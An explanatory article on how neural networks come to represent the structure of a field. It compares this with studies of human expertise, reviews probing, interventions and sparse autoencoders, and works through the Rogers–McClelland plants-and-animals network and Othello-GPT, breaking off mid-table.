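# How neural networks acquire domain-specific regularities and expert-like representations

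## Domain structure, internal representations and how they are measured

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, that training tunes using examples. Networks trained on data from one field, such as chess games or protein sequences, often develop internal states that follow the structure of that field, although nobody described the structure to them. The patterns that hold across a field's data are called its domain regularities, such as the rules of a game or the way certain parts of a protein change together. Machine learning researchers study how networks acquire these regularities and how closely the result resembles a human specialist's knowledge, borrowing some ideas from the psychology of expertise.

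Researchers disagree about what the networks have acquired. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes one camp that sees superficial mimicry of the training data and another that sees "world models" of the processes behind the data. In the full sense, a world model is an internal representation of a system's state and how it changes, which the network uses to produce its outputs. The paper's own definition requires a representation of the state but not of how it changes.

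### How training produces representations

Training starts from random weights. The network computes an output for each example, and the procedure measures how far the output lies from the correct answer. It then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, wrote the total error as

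$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\sum_{j}(y_{j,c}-d_{j,c})^2$$

where $y_{j,c}$ is the actual value of output $j$ on example $c$ and $d_{j,c}$ is the desired value. Each weight $w$ then changes by $-\varepsilon\,\partial E/\partial w$, with $\varepsilon$ a small step size. Modern training uses other error measures and refinements of the step, but the loop is the same. Often the data supply the correct answer themselves: the next move in a game record, or an amino acid that the researchers have hidden from the network. Many networks go through a first, large round of this (pretraining) and then a smaller one on a particular task or kind of data (fine-tuning).

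As a network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. A representation is a pattern in the activations that varies systematically with some fact about the input or the world that produced it. Representations arise because some patterns of activations make the error smaller, even though the error formula has no term for them.

A small experiment in the 1986 paper shows this. Rumelhart and his colleagues took two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all, and turned them into 104 facts of the form "Colin has aunt Jennifer". They trained a network to give the third term from the first two. Every person had a separate input unit, so the input did not indicate anyone's nationality or age, but the network had to represent each person in a layer of only six units. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, one of the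 six units separated the English from the Italians, another encoded the person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Most of the units ignored nationality, so the network represented an English person and their Italian counterpart in nearly the same way, and what it learned from one tree carried over to the other. It answered correctly on the four facts held back from training. Four facts make a tiny test, but the mechanism is fairly clear. Generation and branch determine who can be whose aunt, and encoding them takes less capacity than storing each fact separately.

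Predicting a sequence can also require a network to track something it never observes. If a process with hidden states generates the sequence, the best possible predictor has to maintain probabilities for which state the process is in. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports a test of this on transformers, the network design behind current language models. The researchers calculated in advance the shape these probabilities should form, which for one process is an intricate fractal, and found a close match in the trained network's activations.

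A network may still fail to find the true structure, because limited data usually fit many rules. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to adopt some of these rules over others. The network may learn a heuristic, a local rule that gives the right answer in many cases without representing the general principle. A shortcut is a heuristic that relies on a cue correlated with the answer in the training data but unconnected with it in the world, as when a network recognises boats by the water around them.

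### Human expertise in two experiments

Claims that a network has "expert-like" representations rely on psychologists' findings about human experts, and two experiments have shaped this comparison most.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed chess positions for five seconds to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner, and asked them to rebuild each position from memory. On middle-game positions from real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters shuffled the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. General memory therefore could not explain the master's skill. Memory for particular games could not explain it either, because the master recognised four of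 nine further positions but scored about the same on those (83%) as on the rest (79%).

Chase and Simon proposed that masters see familiar groups of pieces, or chunks. Short-term memory has room for perhaps five items, but if each item is a pattern of four or five related pieces, a whole position nearly fits. The players' timing supported this, since they put down pieces in quick bursts separated by pauses.

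The 1973 study had only three players, too few to detect small effects, and it missed a slight expert advantage on random boards. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest group recalled random boards better than the weakest in all but the 1973 study. The advantage is about one extra piece for every 400 points of chess rating, compared with about five on real positions. Gobet and Simon attribute it to familiar chunks that occur in random positions by chance. A later meta-analysis, *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, extended the finding beyond chess. Scrambling therefore greatly reduces the expert's advantage but does not abolish it, as the textbook version claims it does.

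The second experiment, in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981), tested how experts classify problems. Eight advanced PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics sorted 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them, without solving them. The two groups made about the same number of piles, 8.4 and 8.6 on average, but the experts took longer, at 45 seconds a problem against 30. The undergraduates made piles of "rotational things" or "blocks on inclined planes". The PhD students grouped problems that looked nothing alike but could be solved with the same law, such as conservation of energy or Newton's second law.

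In real textbooks, though, problems with similar surface features often share a principle, so Chi and her colleagues wrote 20 new problems in which the two varied independently. One pair had identical text except for the question at the end. A novice sorted these problems by the objects in them, while a physics professor sorted all but one by the law the researchers had assigned. A fourth-year undergraduate sorted by principle but split those groups according to the objects involved. Chi's team reported results person by person, so this follow-up is more useful as an illustration of the contrast than as a measurement of it. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that even experts did clearly worse when surface similarity was misleading, although they judged mostly by underlying principle.

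A network's representation is expert-like if it distinguishes cases as specialists do, or if it shows behavioural signs of doing so. These signs are either a large advantage on meaningful material or grouping cases by principle when their appearance suggests a different grouping. Whether they amount to expertise depends on which of several competing definitions of expertise one accepts.

### Probes

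Rumelhart and his colleagues could interpret the family-tree network's weights by eye. Networks with millions or billions of weights are too large for that, so researchers use tools. The most common is the probe, a simple model trained to predict a chosen fact from a network's activations. For example, a probe on a chess network might predict whether the king is in check. The researcher collects the network's activations for many positions, labels each position "check" or "no check", trains the probe on some of the positions and tests it on the rest.

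A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the list of activations, $W$ and $b$ are fitted values, and $g$ turns the sum into a prediction. A nonlinear probe adds one or more layers before the prediction and can find more intricate patterns. Suppose a chess network represents separately whether White may still castle and whether Black may. A linear probe can extract either fact, but in general it cannot determine whether exactly one side may castle, because no weighted sum of the two facts gives that answer. A nonlinear probe can, but it is then unclear whether the network had already combined the two facts or the probe combined them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore separates three questions that early work conflated: whether information is present at all, whether a linear probe can extract it, and how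 complex a probe must be to extract it.

A successful probe shows that information can be extracted from a network's representations, but its accuracy may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network learned. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes extracted a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. It also describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the same probe to predict those labels. A probe that does nearly as well on the arbitrary labels as on the real ones has memorised its examples. Linear probes tended to pass this check, while nonlinear probes tended to fail it.

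A probe can also detect a property that is correlated with the one it is meant to detect. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may only be detecting which word is present, since most words belong to only one category. A probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is absent, because the information may be encoded in a form too complicated for the probe.

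The most serious limit of probing is that a probe can succeed on information the network never uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built versions of language tasks in which a property such as verb tense took the same value in every training example, so it could not help with the task. Probes recovered the property from networks trained on these versions about as well as from networks whose task required it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying network internals, therefore treats a probe result as a hypothesis for a later causal test.

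### Floors and ceilings

Even as a measure of what the activations contain, a probe score needs a baseline, because sometimes the answer can be read directly from the input. For example, counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough map of geography before any network has processed them. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model learned only if no function as simple as the probe could have read it directly from the input.

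Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turned the same concern into a correction. The floor is the score that a probe could reach from simple properties of the input alone. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. Then

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Suppose a network has learned to predict the next sound in recordings of birdsong, and a probe estimates the singer's age from the network's activations with an $R^2$ of 0.6. ($R^2$ is the fraction of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for; 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.) In one collection of recordings, loudness and length predict age with an $R^2$ of only 0.1, and the best possible estimate from the full sound reaches 0.7. The share recovered is (0.6 − 0.1) / (0.7 − 0.1), or 83%, which is impressive. In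 another collection, volunteers recorded young birds close up in the nest and adults from far away, so loudness alone predicts age with an $R^2$ of 0.6. The best possible estimate reaches 0.9. If the probe again scores 0.6, the share recovered is (0.6 − 0.6) / (0.9 − 0.6), or zero, and the score gives no evidence that the network represents anything about age beyond loudness.

An earlier study reported that Llama 2, Meta's language model, represents the coordinates of named places. Garg computed a floor for these results, the score achievable using only the short letter sequences in each name. For places around the world the floor was 0.61, but the original probes still recovered between 63% and 77% of what remained above the floors for world and US places. For places within New York City the floor was 0.33 and the published scores were 0.22 and 0.36, so borough names and numbers in the text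 could account for the whole result. Correcting for these floors also changes the interpretation of published probes of an Othello-playing network and of Garg's own probes of a model of single cells.

Comparing a probe's score with its floor and ceiling can also explain a low score. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, and probed them for a quantity that the calculation requires. When the studies became noisier, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because there was less in the data to find, not because the representation had decayed. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the share of the range between them that the probe recovered went from 78% to 82%.

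The result depends on how researchers set the floor. If they leave out an informative property of the input, its contribution is credited to the network. Underestimating the ceiling also inflates the share, and outside artificial tasks researchers can only estimate both numbers. The correction also doesn't show whether the network uses the information.

### Interventions

To test whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers can perform an intervention, in which they change the activations that encode the information and check whether the output changes accordingly. In a chess network, they might alter the activations to encode a bishop on a different square, then check whether the output shifts toward moves that are legal with the bishop there.

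Some interventions delete. If a linear probe has found a direction $w$ that carries a fact, subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it gives

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}\,w$$

and that probe can no longer read the fact. If the network then does worse on its task, the deleted part mattered. Others transplant: in activation patching, the researcher copies part of the activations from one input into the processing of another and sees whether the output moves towards the first. Deletion tests whether the network needs the information, and patching tests whether the information is enough to shift the output.

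A specific, predicted change in the output is much stronger evidence than any probe score. The absence of a change is weak evidence because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a network may hold the same information in several places. Deletion can also damage other information, and then a drop in performance has more than one explanation. A good probe also doesn't reliably show where to intervene. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports on language models answering medical questions, where two methods of finding directions sorted the models' failures into three kinds with nearly equal accuracy, 51.2% and 51.5% (a random control got about 35%). The two methods found quite different directions, and accuracy alone gave no reason to push along one set rather than the other.

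### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and most interventions need a researcher who already has a fact in mind. A sparse autoencoder is a way of searching without one. It is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a combination of a few active items from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns the activations $h$ into a list of coefficients $z$, usually several times longer than $h$, in which nearly every entry is zero. That is the sparsity. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero coefficient by the matching dictionary item, a direction in activation space, and adds up the results to rebuild $h$. In the standard version, training minimises

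$$\lVert h - Dz\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary items. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many items at once, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each item most strongly and try to name what they share. An item that responds to an identifiable property is a feature (the word also covers any single direction in activation space that does so). In a protein network, one feature might respond only where the protein binds a metal.

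Sparse autoencoders can find regularities that nobody thought to look for, but the features they find are not a definitive list of the network's concepts. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain the same autoencoder from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features reappear. A general feature may also miss cases it should cover. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for that word activates instead. When researchers already know which concept they are looking for, sparse autoencoders may have no advantage over simpler methods. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which sparse autoencoder features did not consistently beat simple linear methods on probing tasks. Even if a feature has a convincing name, researchers still need to intervene on it to show that it affects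 the output.

### Transfer tests and the study of errors

Transfer is the first of two further methods, both based on behaviour. It measures how much learning one task helps a network with another that depends on the same structure. For example, a researcher might take a network pretrained on protein sequences, fine-tune it on a few hundred measurements of how well proteins withstand heat, and compare it with an identical network that had no pretraining. A large advantage suggests that the pretrained network learned something useful for the new task, but does not show what it learned. A shortcut that happens to work on both tasks transfers as well as a principle does. A poor result is also ambiguous, because fine-tuning may have failed to use structure the network had already learned.

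Researchers can test probes in the same way. Garg re-examined probes that detect whether a statement is true. On sentences that compare two numbers, the wording alone predicted the right answer 97% to 99% of the time, so a high probe score there was little evidence that the probe detected truth. When Garg moved the probes from number comparisons to statements about Spanish–English translations, the wording patterns learned from the first set were useless, with 49% accuracy, but the published probes still reached 97%.

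Errors can show which rule a learner is using, provided that the test includes cases where the possible rules give different answers. Chi and her colleagues included two problems that used the vocabulary of energy but had to be solved by conservation of momentum. A novice put both under "Conservation of Energy". On ordinary problems, that student's reliance on vocabulary would often have given the right answer and so gone unnoticed. Similarly, a photograph of a boat on a trailer can test whether a network recognises boats by the water around them. A single mistake can have many causes, so researchers need to change only the suspected cue and see whether the errors change with it.

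A program can score perfectly without containing a model of the game it is tested on. Li and colleagues imagine one that produces the next board of a tic-tac-toe game by looking it up in a table of every possible sequence of moves.

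## Plants and animals: a small network whose learning can be calculated

Researchers usually find out what a network has learned by testing it after training. One small network learns which properties belong to which plants and animals, and for a simplified version of it, researchers can use a formula to calculate the order and timing of learning and the mistakes the network makes along the way.

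David Rumelhart, who also worked on the family-tree network, designed the original network around 1990. Rogers and McClelland (2003), in *Semantic Cognition*, developed it into a model of how people acquire everyday knowledge. The network learns about eight living things: robin, canary, salmon, sunfish, oak, pine, rose and daisy. Each input combines one of these items with one of four relations ("is a", "is", "can" or "has"), and the network must activate the correct properties. For "canary" and "can", these are grow, move, fly and sing. As in the family-tree network, each item has its own input unit, so the input does not indicate which items are alike. The item units feed a layer of eight units, whose activations are the network's representation of the item.

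Rogers and McClelland paused training at intervals to compare the eight representations. After 50 passes through the facts, they were all nearly the same. After 100, the plants had separated from the animals, but neither group had a sensible order within it, and the oak was closer to the rose than to the pine. By 150 passes, the birds had separated from the fish and the trees from the flowers, and each species had a distinct representation within its group.

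The network learns in this order because some properties vary together. Having skin, moving and being called an animal always go together, and the items without these properties have roots and are called plants. The corrections for all these properties therefore push the representations of animals and plants apart. The differences between birds and fish involve fewer items. While the network still represents a canary and a salmon alike, a weight change that helps it predict that the canary flies also makes it predict that the salmon flies, and the next salmon example largely reverses the change.

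How often a property occurs affects learning much less than whether it occurs with other properties. Three of the eight items are yellow and only two have wings, but the network learned that the canary has wings well before it learned that it is yellow, because wings occur together with feathers and flight, while yellow doesn't consistently occur with any other property. In another simulation, with 16 invented items, every property belonged to exactly four items. The network learned properties that always occurred together much faster than properties assigned to items at random.

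### Splitting the table into modes

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) made the problem solvable by removing the relations and making every unit linear, so that each unit's output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Two layers of weights, $W^1$ and $W^2$, turn an item $x$ into predicted properties $\hat{y} = W^2W^1x$. A single layer could compute anything this network can, but the second layer changes how the network learns.

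One of their examples has four items and seven properties:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits any such table into modes. Each mode links a pattern across the items to a pattern across the properties, and its singular value $s$ measures how strong the link is. To find the modes here, count the properties that each pair of items shares:

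$$M=\begin{pmatrix}3&2&1&1\\2&3&1&1\\1&1&3&2\\1&1&2&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $M$ by the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1), which treats all items alike, scales that pattern by 7. Multiplying it by (1, 1, −1, −1), which contrasts animals with plants, scales the pattern by 3. The patterns that contrast canary with salmon, (1, −1, 0, 0), and oak with rose, (0, 0, 1, −1), are unchanged. The table's singular values are the square roots of these factors, √7, √3, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 12, the number of ones in the table, and the contrast between animals and plants accounts for 3 of the 12.

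### The learning curve

Let $a$ be the strength with which the network has learned a mode so far. It is the product of the mode's strengths in the two layers, and each layer changes in proportion to the other layer's strength and to the remaining error. If the two start out equal, then

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a)$$

where $\tau$ is a unit of training time that shrinks as the learning steps get larger. Starting from a small strength $a_0$, the solution is

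$$a(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/a_0}$$

This is an S-shaped curve. While $a$ is tiny it grows exponentially at a rate of $2s/\tau$, so a strong mode gets away from zero much sooner than a weak one. Growth then slows as $a$ approaches $s$. The mode reaches half its final strength at

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right)$$

With $a_0 = 0.001$, the example gives these times:

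| Mode | $s$ | Half strength, two layers | Half strength, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.49τ | 0.69τ |
| Animals or plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.15τ | 0.69τ |
| Canary or salmon | 1 | 3.45τ | 0.69τ |
| Oak or rose | 1 | 3.45τ | 0.69τ |

The last column shows the effect of the second layer. In a network with one layer, each mode's strength grows as $s(1-e^{-t/\tau})$, apart from a small term for its starting strength, so all the modes reach half strength at the same time. The broad-to-narrow order therefore requires both structured data and depth.

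The steps look more sudden when the starting weights are smaller. At $a_0 = 0.001$, the animal–plant mode takes about 1.3τ to climb from 10% to 90% of its final strength, and its climb overlaps with those of the modes before and after it. If $a_0$ is a thousand times smaller, the climb takes just as long, but the three modes reach half strength further apart, at 2.79τ, 4.15τ and 6.91τ, so learning looks like long pauses broken by jumps.

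Saxe and colleagues proved that this order also holds for data from a random branching process, in which each property passes down a family tree and occasionally flips at a branch. In such data, a broader distinction always has a larger singular value, so a deep linear network learns it earlier, even with no hierarchy built into the network.

### Temporary errors

The theory also predicts that the network will pick up some false beliefs and then lose them. In the example, its prediction that a salmon can fly is

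$$\tfrac14 f_1+\tfrac14 f_2-\tfrac12 f_3$$

where $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are the fractions learned so far of the shared, animal–plant and canary–salmon modes. The first two raise the prediction because one of the two animals does fly, and until the network can tell them apart, its best guess for both is the average. With $a_0 = 0.001$ the prediction climbs to about 0.38 at 2.6τ and then returns to zero as the network learns the third mode. The total error over the whole table falls throughout. A one-layer network never makes this kind of error, because each of its predictions moves steadily towards the correct value.

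Rogers and McClelland saw the same thing in their nonlinear network. In a larger simulation, the pine was the only plant without leaves. After 1,500 passes the network still predicted leaves for it, despite 150 examples showing that it had none.

Children make mistakes that look similar. The psychologist Susan Carey found that some children seemed to believe that worms have bones, and children in a study by Rochel Gelman said that an echidna had feet when its picture showed none. Many psychologists took such answers as evidence that children reason from causal theories, for example that an animal needs feet to move. Rogers and McClelland gave their partly trained network only one fact about a new item, that it had fur, and the network predicted that the item had legs and could move.

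This shows that a learner can make such errors without a causal theory, though children may still have one. The comparison is also loose, because the network predicted leaves for the pine despite repeated correction, whereas a child who says that worms have bones may never have been told otherwise. Rogers and McClelland aimed to reproduce the general pattern of children's answers rather than fit measurements of them.

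Evidence on the order of learning is mixed too. Rogers and McClelland describe in *A Parallel Distributed Processing approach to semantic cognition* how infants first treat members of broad categories as alike and only later make subtler distinctions, which fits the theory. Naming fits less well, because people learn middle-level names such as "bird" faster than "animal" or "robin", while in the theory the broadest category is always learned fastest from simple branching data. Saxe and colleagues reply that naming studies test older children, and that a middle level can come first if its categories differ sharply enough from one another. In Rogers and McClelland's simulations, the order in which the network learned names also depended on how often it encountered each one.

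### Simulated expertise

To simulate expertise, Rogers and McClelland varied how often a 21-item version of the network received examples of each kind. A "bird expert" received eight times as many examples about birds as about fish, and a "fish expert" the reverse. After 8,000 passes, the bird expert named all four birds by species but called every fish "fish". The fish expert did the opposite. Each network also represented the species in its own field as further apart.

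The bird expert had also encountered the names of bird species more often, which might explain the result. Rogers and McClelland therefore repeated the simulation with all names equally frequent and only the other facts unbalanced. Each expert still gave the specific names of three of the four species in its own field and none of the four in the other. The bird expert's experience of what birds look like and do had separated its representations of the bird species, which made their names easier to learn.

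Human experts also tend to name things in their field at the specific level, but they don't all group those things in the same way. Landscape architects, park maintenance workers and biologists, for example, sort the same trees into different groups. Rogers and McClelland imitated this by training one network mostly on what things look like and another mostly on what they can do. Both learned every fact to within 0.1 of the correct value, so a test of their answers would have found almost no difference between them. Their representations, however, differed considerably. The network trained mostly on what things can do grouped the items into familiar biological categories, while the one trained mostly on appearance grouped them more arbitrarily, by shared looks such as being yellow.

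The linear theory explains only part of this. More frequent examples speed up learning, but if two linear networks start from tiny weights and fully learn the same table, they end up with the same similarities among items, no matter how often each item appeared. The lasting differences between Rogers and McClelland's networks probably come from their nonlinear units, whose errors never quite reach zero. These simulations also treat expertise only as exposure to a fixed list of properties, whereas birdwatchers, as Rogers and McClelland acknowledge, also learn to look for markings that most people never notice.

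### Other networks and messier data

The formula applies only to linear networks, which, like linear probes, can't learn a rule such as "exactly one of these two is present". The derivation also assumes small learning steps, unrelated inputs and a network that has learned almost nothing beforehand, so it doesn't describe fine-tuning.

Neural networks can also find structure in messier data, which makes the use of tidy data less of a problem. Saxe and colleagues showed that a deep linear network can find a category of 40 items and 40 properties hidden in a noisy table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, although it misses a category completely if the pattern is too faint. *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences* reports that three kinds of network found complex semantic relationships among 720 words after training on more than five million words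 of speech to children. Critics have also long complained that Rogers and McClelland wrote most of the properties by hand. In *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition*, Gureckis reports recreating several of their results from raw pixels.

Nonlinear networks also learn in this order. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a two-layer transformer, trained on natural language, that separated animals from plants before it learned finer distinctions. In an idealised model of this training, the modes with the largest singular values again grow first. The mode that all four items share also has a counterpart. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck (2024) found that image networks begin by matching the overall frequencies of the possible answers and ignoring the input, and proved that deep linear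 networks with an adjustable constant in each output must do the same.

Most later work measures a different order, from simple statistics to complex ones. *Position* (2026) summarises findings that image classifiers first use the average image of each class, then how pairs of pixels vary together, and only later patterns among three or more pixels. Language models start with the frequencies of single words and soon learn which words tend to follow others. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) found that, on data matching the real data only in its simpler statistics, networks improved at first and then got worse as they came to depend on more complex statistics. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) extends the result to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

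This order differs slightly from the one Saxe and colleagues derived. All the modes in their theory are equally simple, and only their strength determines which the network learns first. Simple patterns in real data are often strong as well, so the two explanations are hard to separate. *Position* itself raises the possibility that networks merely favour frequent patterns, which happen to be simple in the data people collect.

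That can't be the whole explanation, at least for artificial data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes tasks in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the answer perfectly. The networks used only the simple one. Scrambling it reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex features made no difference. An inductive bias like this can turn an early heuristic into a permanent shortcut, because once the simple feature predicts every training answer, little error is left to drive further learning.

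The amount of data can change which rule a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the complexity of a rule and the errors it leaves. A complex rule is favored only when there are enough examples for its better predictions to outweigh its added complexity. In the paper's partly synthetic tests, networks moved from shortcuts to complex features as the data grew, much as the theory predicted. Less data can sometimes be better, because a small dataset can keep a network from adopting a complex cue that is unreliable.

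Some rules have no simpler part to learn first. In a parity task, the answer depends on whether an odd number of certain inputs are switched on. When the inputs are random, knowing all but one of those inputs doesn't help predict the answer. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites recent experiments on such rules in which transformers' bias toward simplicity was so strong that researchers could construct noisy datasets that the transformers failed to learn from.

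## Othello: a board reconstructed from lists of moves

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Its training data record the square played on each move but not the state of the board. Yet researchers can recover the contents of almost every square from the network's activations, and when they edit the encoded board, its predictions change to match. They still disagree about whether the network works out the board using one general procedure or a large collection of local rules.

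### The game and the network

Two players take turns on an 8 × 8 board, using discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre, and Black moves first. A player must put a disc on an empty square so that at least one opposing disc lies in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then turns over all the trapped discs. A player who has no such move passes.

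A disc can flip many times in a game, so its colour depends on who placed it and whether it has since flipped an odd or even number of times. The move list records only where each disc was placed.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of Othello moves. Each square had an arbitrary number, so the input did not indicate which squares were neighbours. They trained one version on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves, which followed the rules but involved no strategy.

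On games held back from training, the random-game network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with a certain opening move, a quarter of all possible games. The top prediction of a network trained on the remaining games was illegal only 0.02% of the time. Most later studies use the random-game network.

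### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than their error rate of about 27% on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time after the seventh layer, compared with about 26% on the random network. The researchers concluded that the network encoded the board in a nonlinear form.

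They then tested whether the network used this encoding. To turn over a disc in the encoded board, they repeatedly adjusted the activations $x$ by

$$x \leftarrow x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x),B')}{\partial x}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probe's prediction, $B'$ is the edited board, $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch between them and $\alpha$ is a step size. This is the usual training procedure applied to the activations, with all the weights fixed. One edit was not enough, because the next layer tended to restore the original disc, so the researchers repeated the edit at every later layer.

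If the edited board had nine legal moves, for example, the researchers took the network's top nine predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Across 1,000 test positions, the average number of errors against the edited board fell from 2.68 without the intervention to 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorised positions can't explain this second result, because no game in the network's training data led to any of those boards.

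Editing one square at a time also showed which discs a prediction depended on. In the random-game network, these were almost always the discs that made the move legal. Many other discs also mattered in the championship network, as expected for a network trained on games between players who were trying to win.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labelled discs "mine" if they belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if they belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe was right 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% when the labels were black and white.

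The gap arises because a disc's color depends on the product of two quantities. Let $m$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $p$ be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when $m \times p = 1$ and white when $m \times p = -1$. A linear probe can add $m$ and $p$ but can't multiply them, for the same reason that it can't determine whether exactly one side may castle in chess. A nonlinear probe can multiply them, and its success made the network's encoding look more complicated than it was.

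The rules treat Black and White alike, so the network can work out the legal moves from which discs belong to the player about to move, without representing their colours. Consistent with this, Nanda and colleagues found that some of the network's attention heads, which gather information from earlier moves, use only one player's moves.

The new labels also made interventions simpler. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added a fixed direction to the activations at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the earlier method. When they used this approach to remove a disc, it left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the earlier method. They warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, since black and white had seemed the obvious labels.

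They found another direction that marks the discs that have just turned over. Subtracting it for one of those discs made the network predict moves as if the disc had not turned, and errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders and found features that seemed to mark stable discs, which can never turn over again. This finding is less certain because the features varied between training runs and may only reflect edges and corners.

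### How much of the board comes from the flips

A probe could score well by recording who placed each disc and ignoring any later flips. Garg measured how well, using 1,000 random games in which the network's top choice was legal in 99.94% of positions. The baseline was the accuracy a simple model could reach using only when each disc was placed and by whom, without working out which discs were flipped. The maximum possible accuracy was 1, because the moves determine the board.

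| Labels | Probe | Floor | Probe accuracy | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.89 | 45% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |

The linear probe for black and white did worse than a record of who placed each disc, so it gives no evidence that the network tracks flips. The probe for "mine" and "yours" recovered nearly all the changes that flips make to the board. The nonlinear probe scored only 0.89, partly because Garg's probes had fewer training examples than the original ones.

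The result depends on what the floor leaves out. Garg points out that a floor that approximated the flips with rough rules would be higher, leaving less for the probe to recover. The network itself may use rough rules of this kind.

### A bag of local rules

A person following a move list would replay the game, updating the board after each move. Othello-GPT has only eight layers and a game can have 60 moves, so it can't replay a whole game by making one update per layer.

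*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 report by Jennifer Lin and colleagues, proposed that the network instead computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. The team could not rule out that the network had also learned a single compact procedure. For example, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, one neuron (a single unit) in an early layer applies a rule that shifts the encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

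A4 is on the edge of the board, and the other three squares lead from it towards the centre. D4 is one of the four starting squares, so it always has a disc on it. Suppose Black has just played A4. White moves next, so "yours" means black. The rule checks only that B4 and C4 are occupied, not what colour they are, and its success depends on the discs already there:

| B4 | C4 | D4 | Effect of Black's move on this line | Rule's answer |
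|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | Black | B4 and C4 turn black | Correct |
| White | Black | Black | B4 turns black | Correct |
| White | Black | White | B4 turns black | Wrong about D4 |
| Black | White | Black | Nothing turns over | Wrong about C4 |

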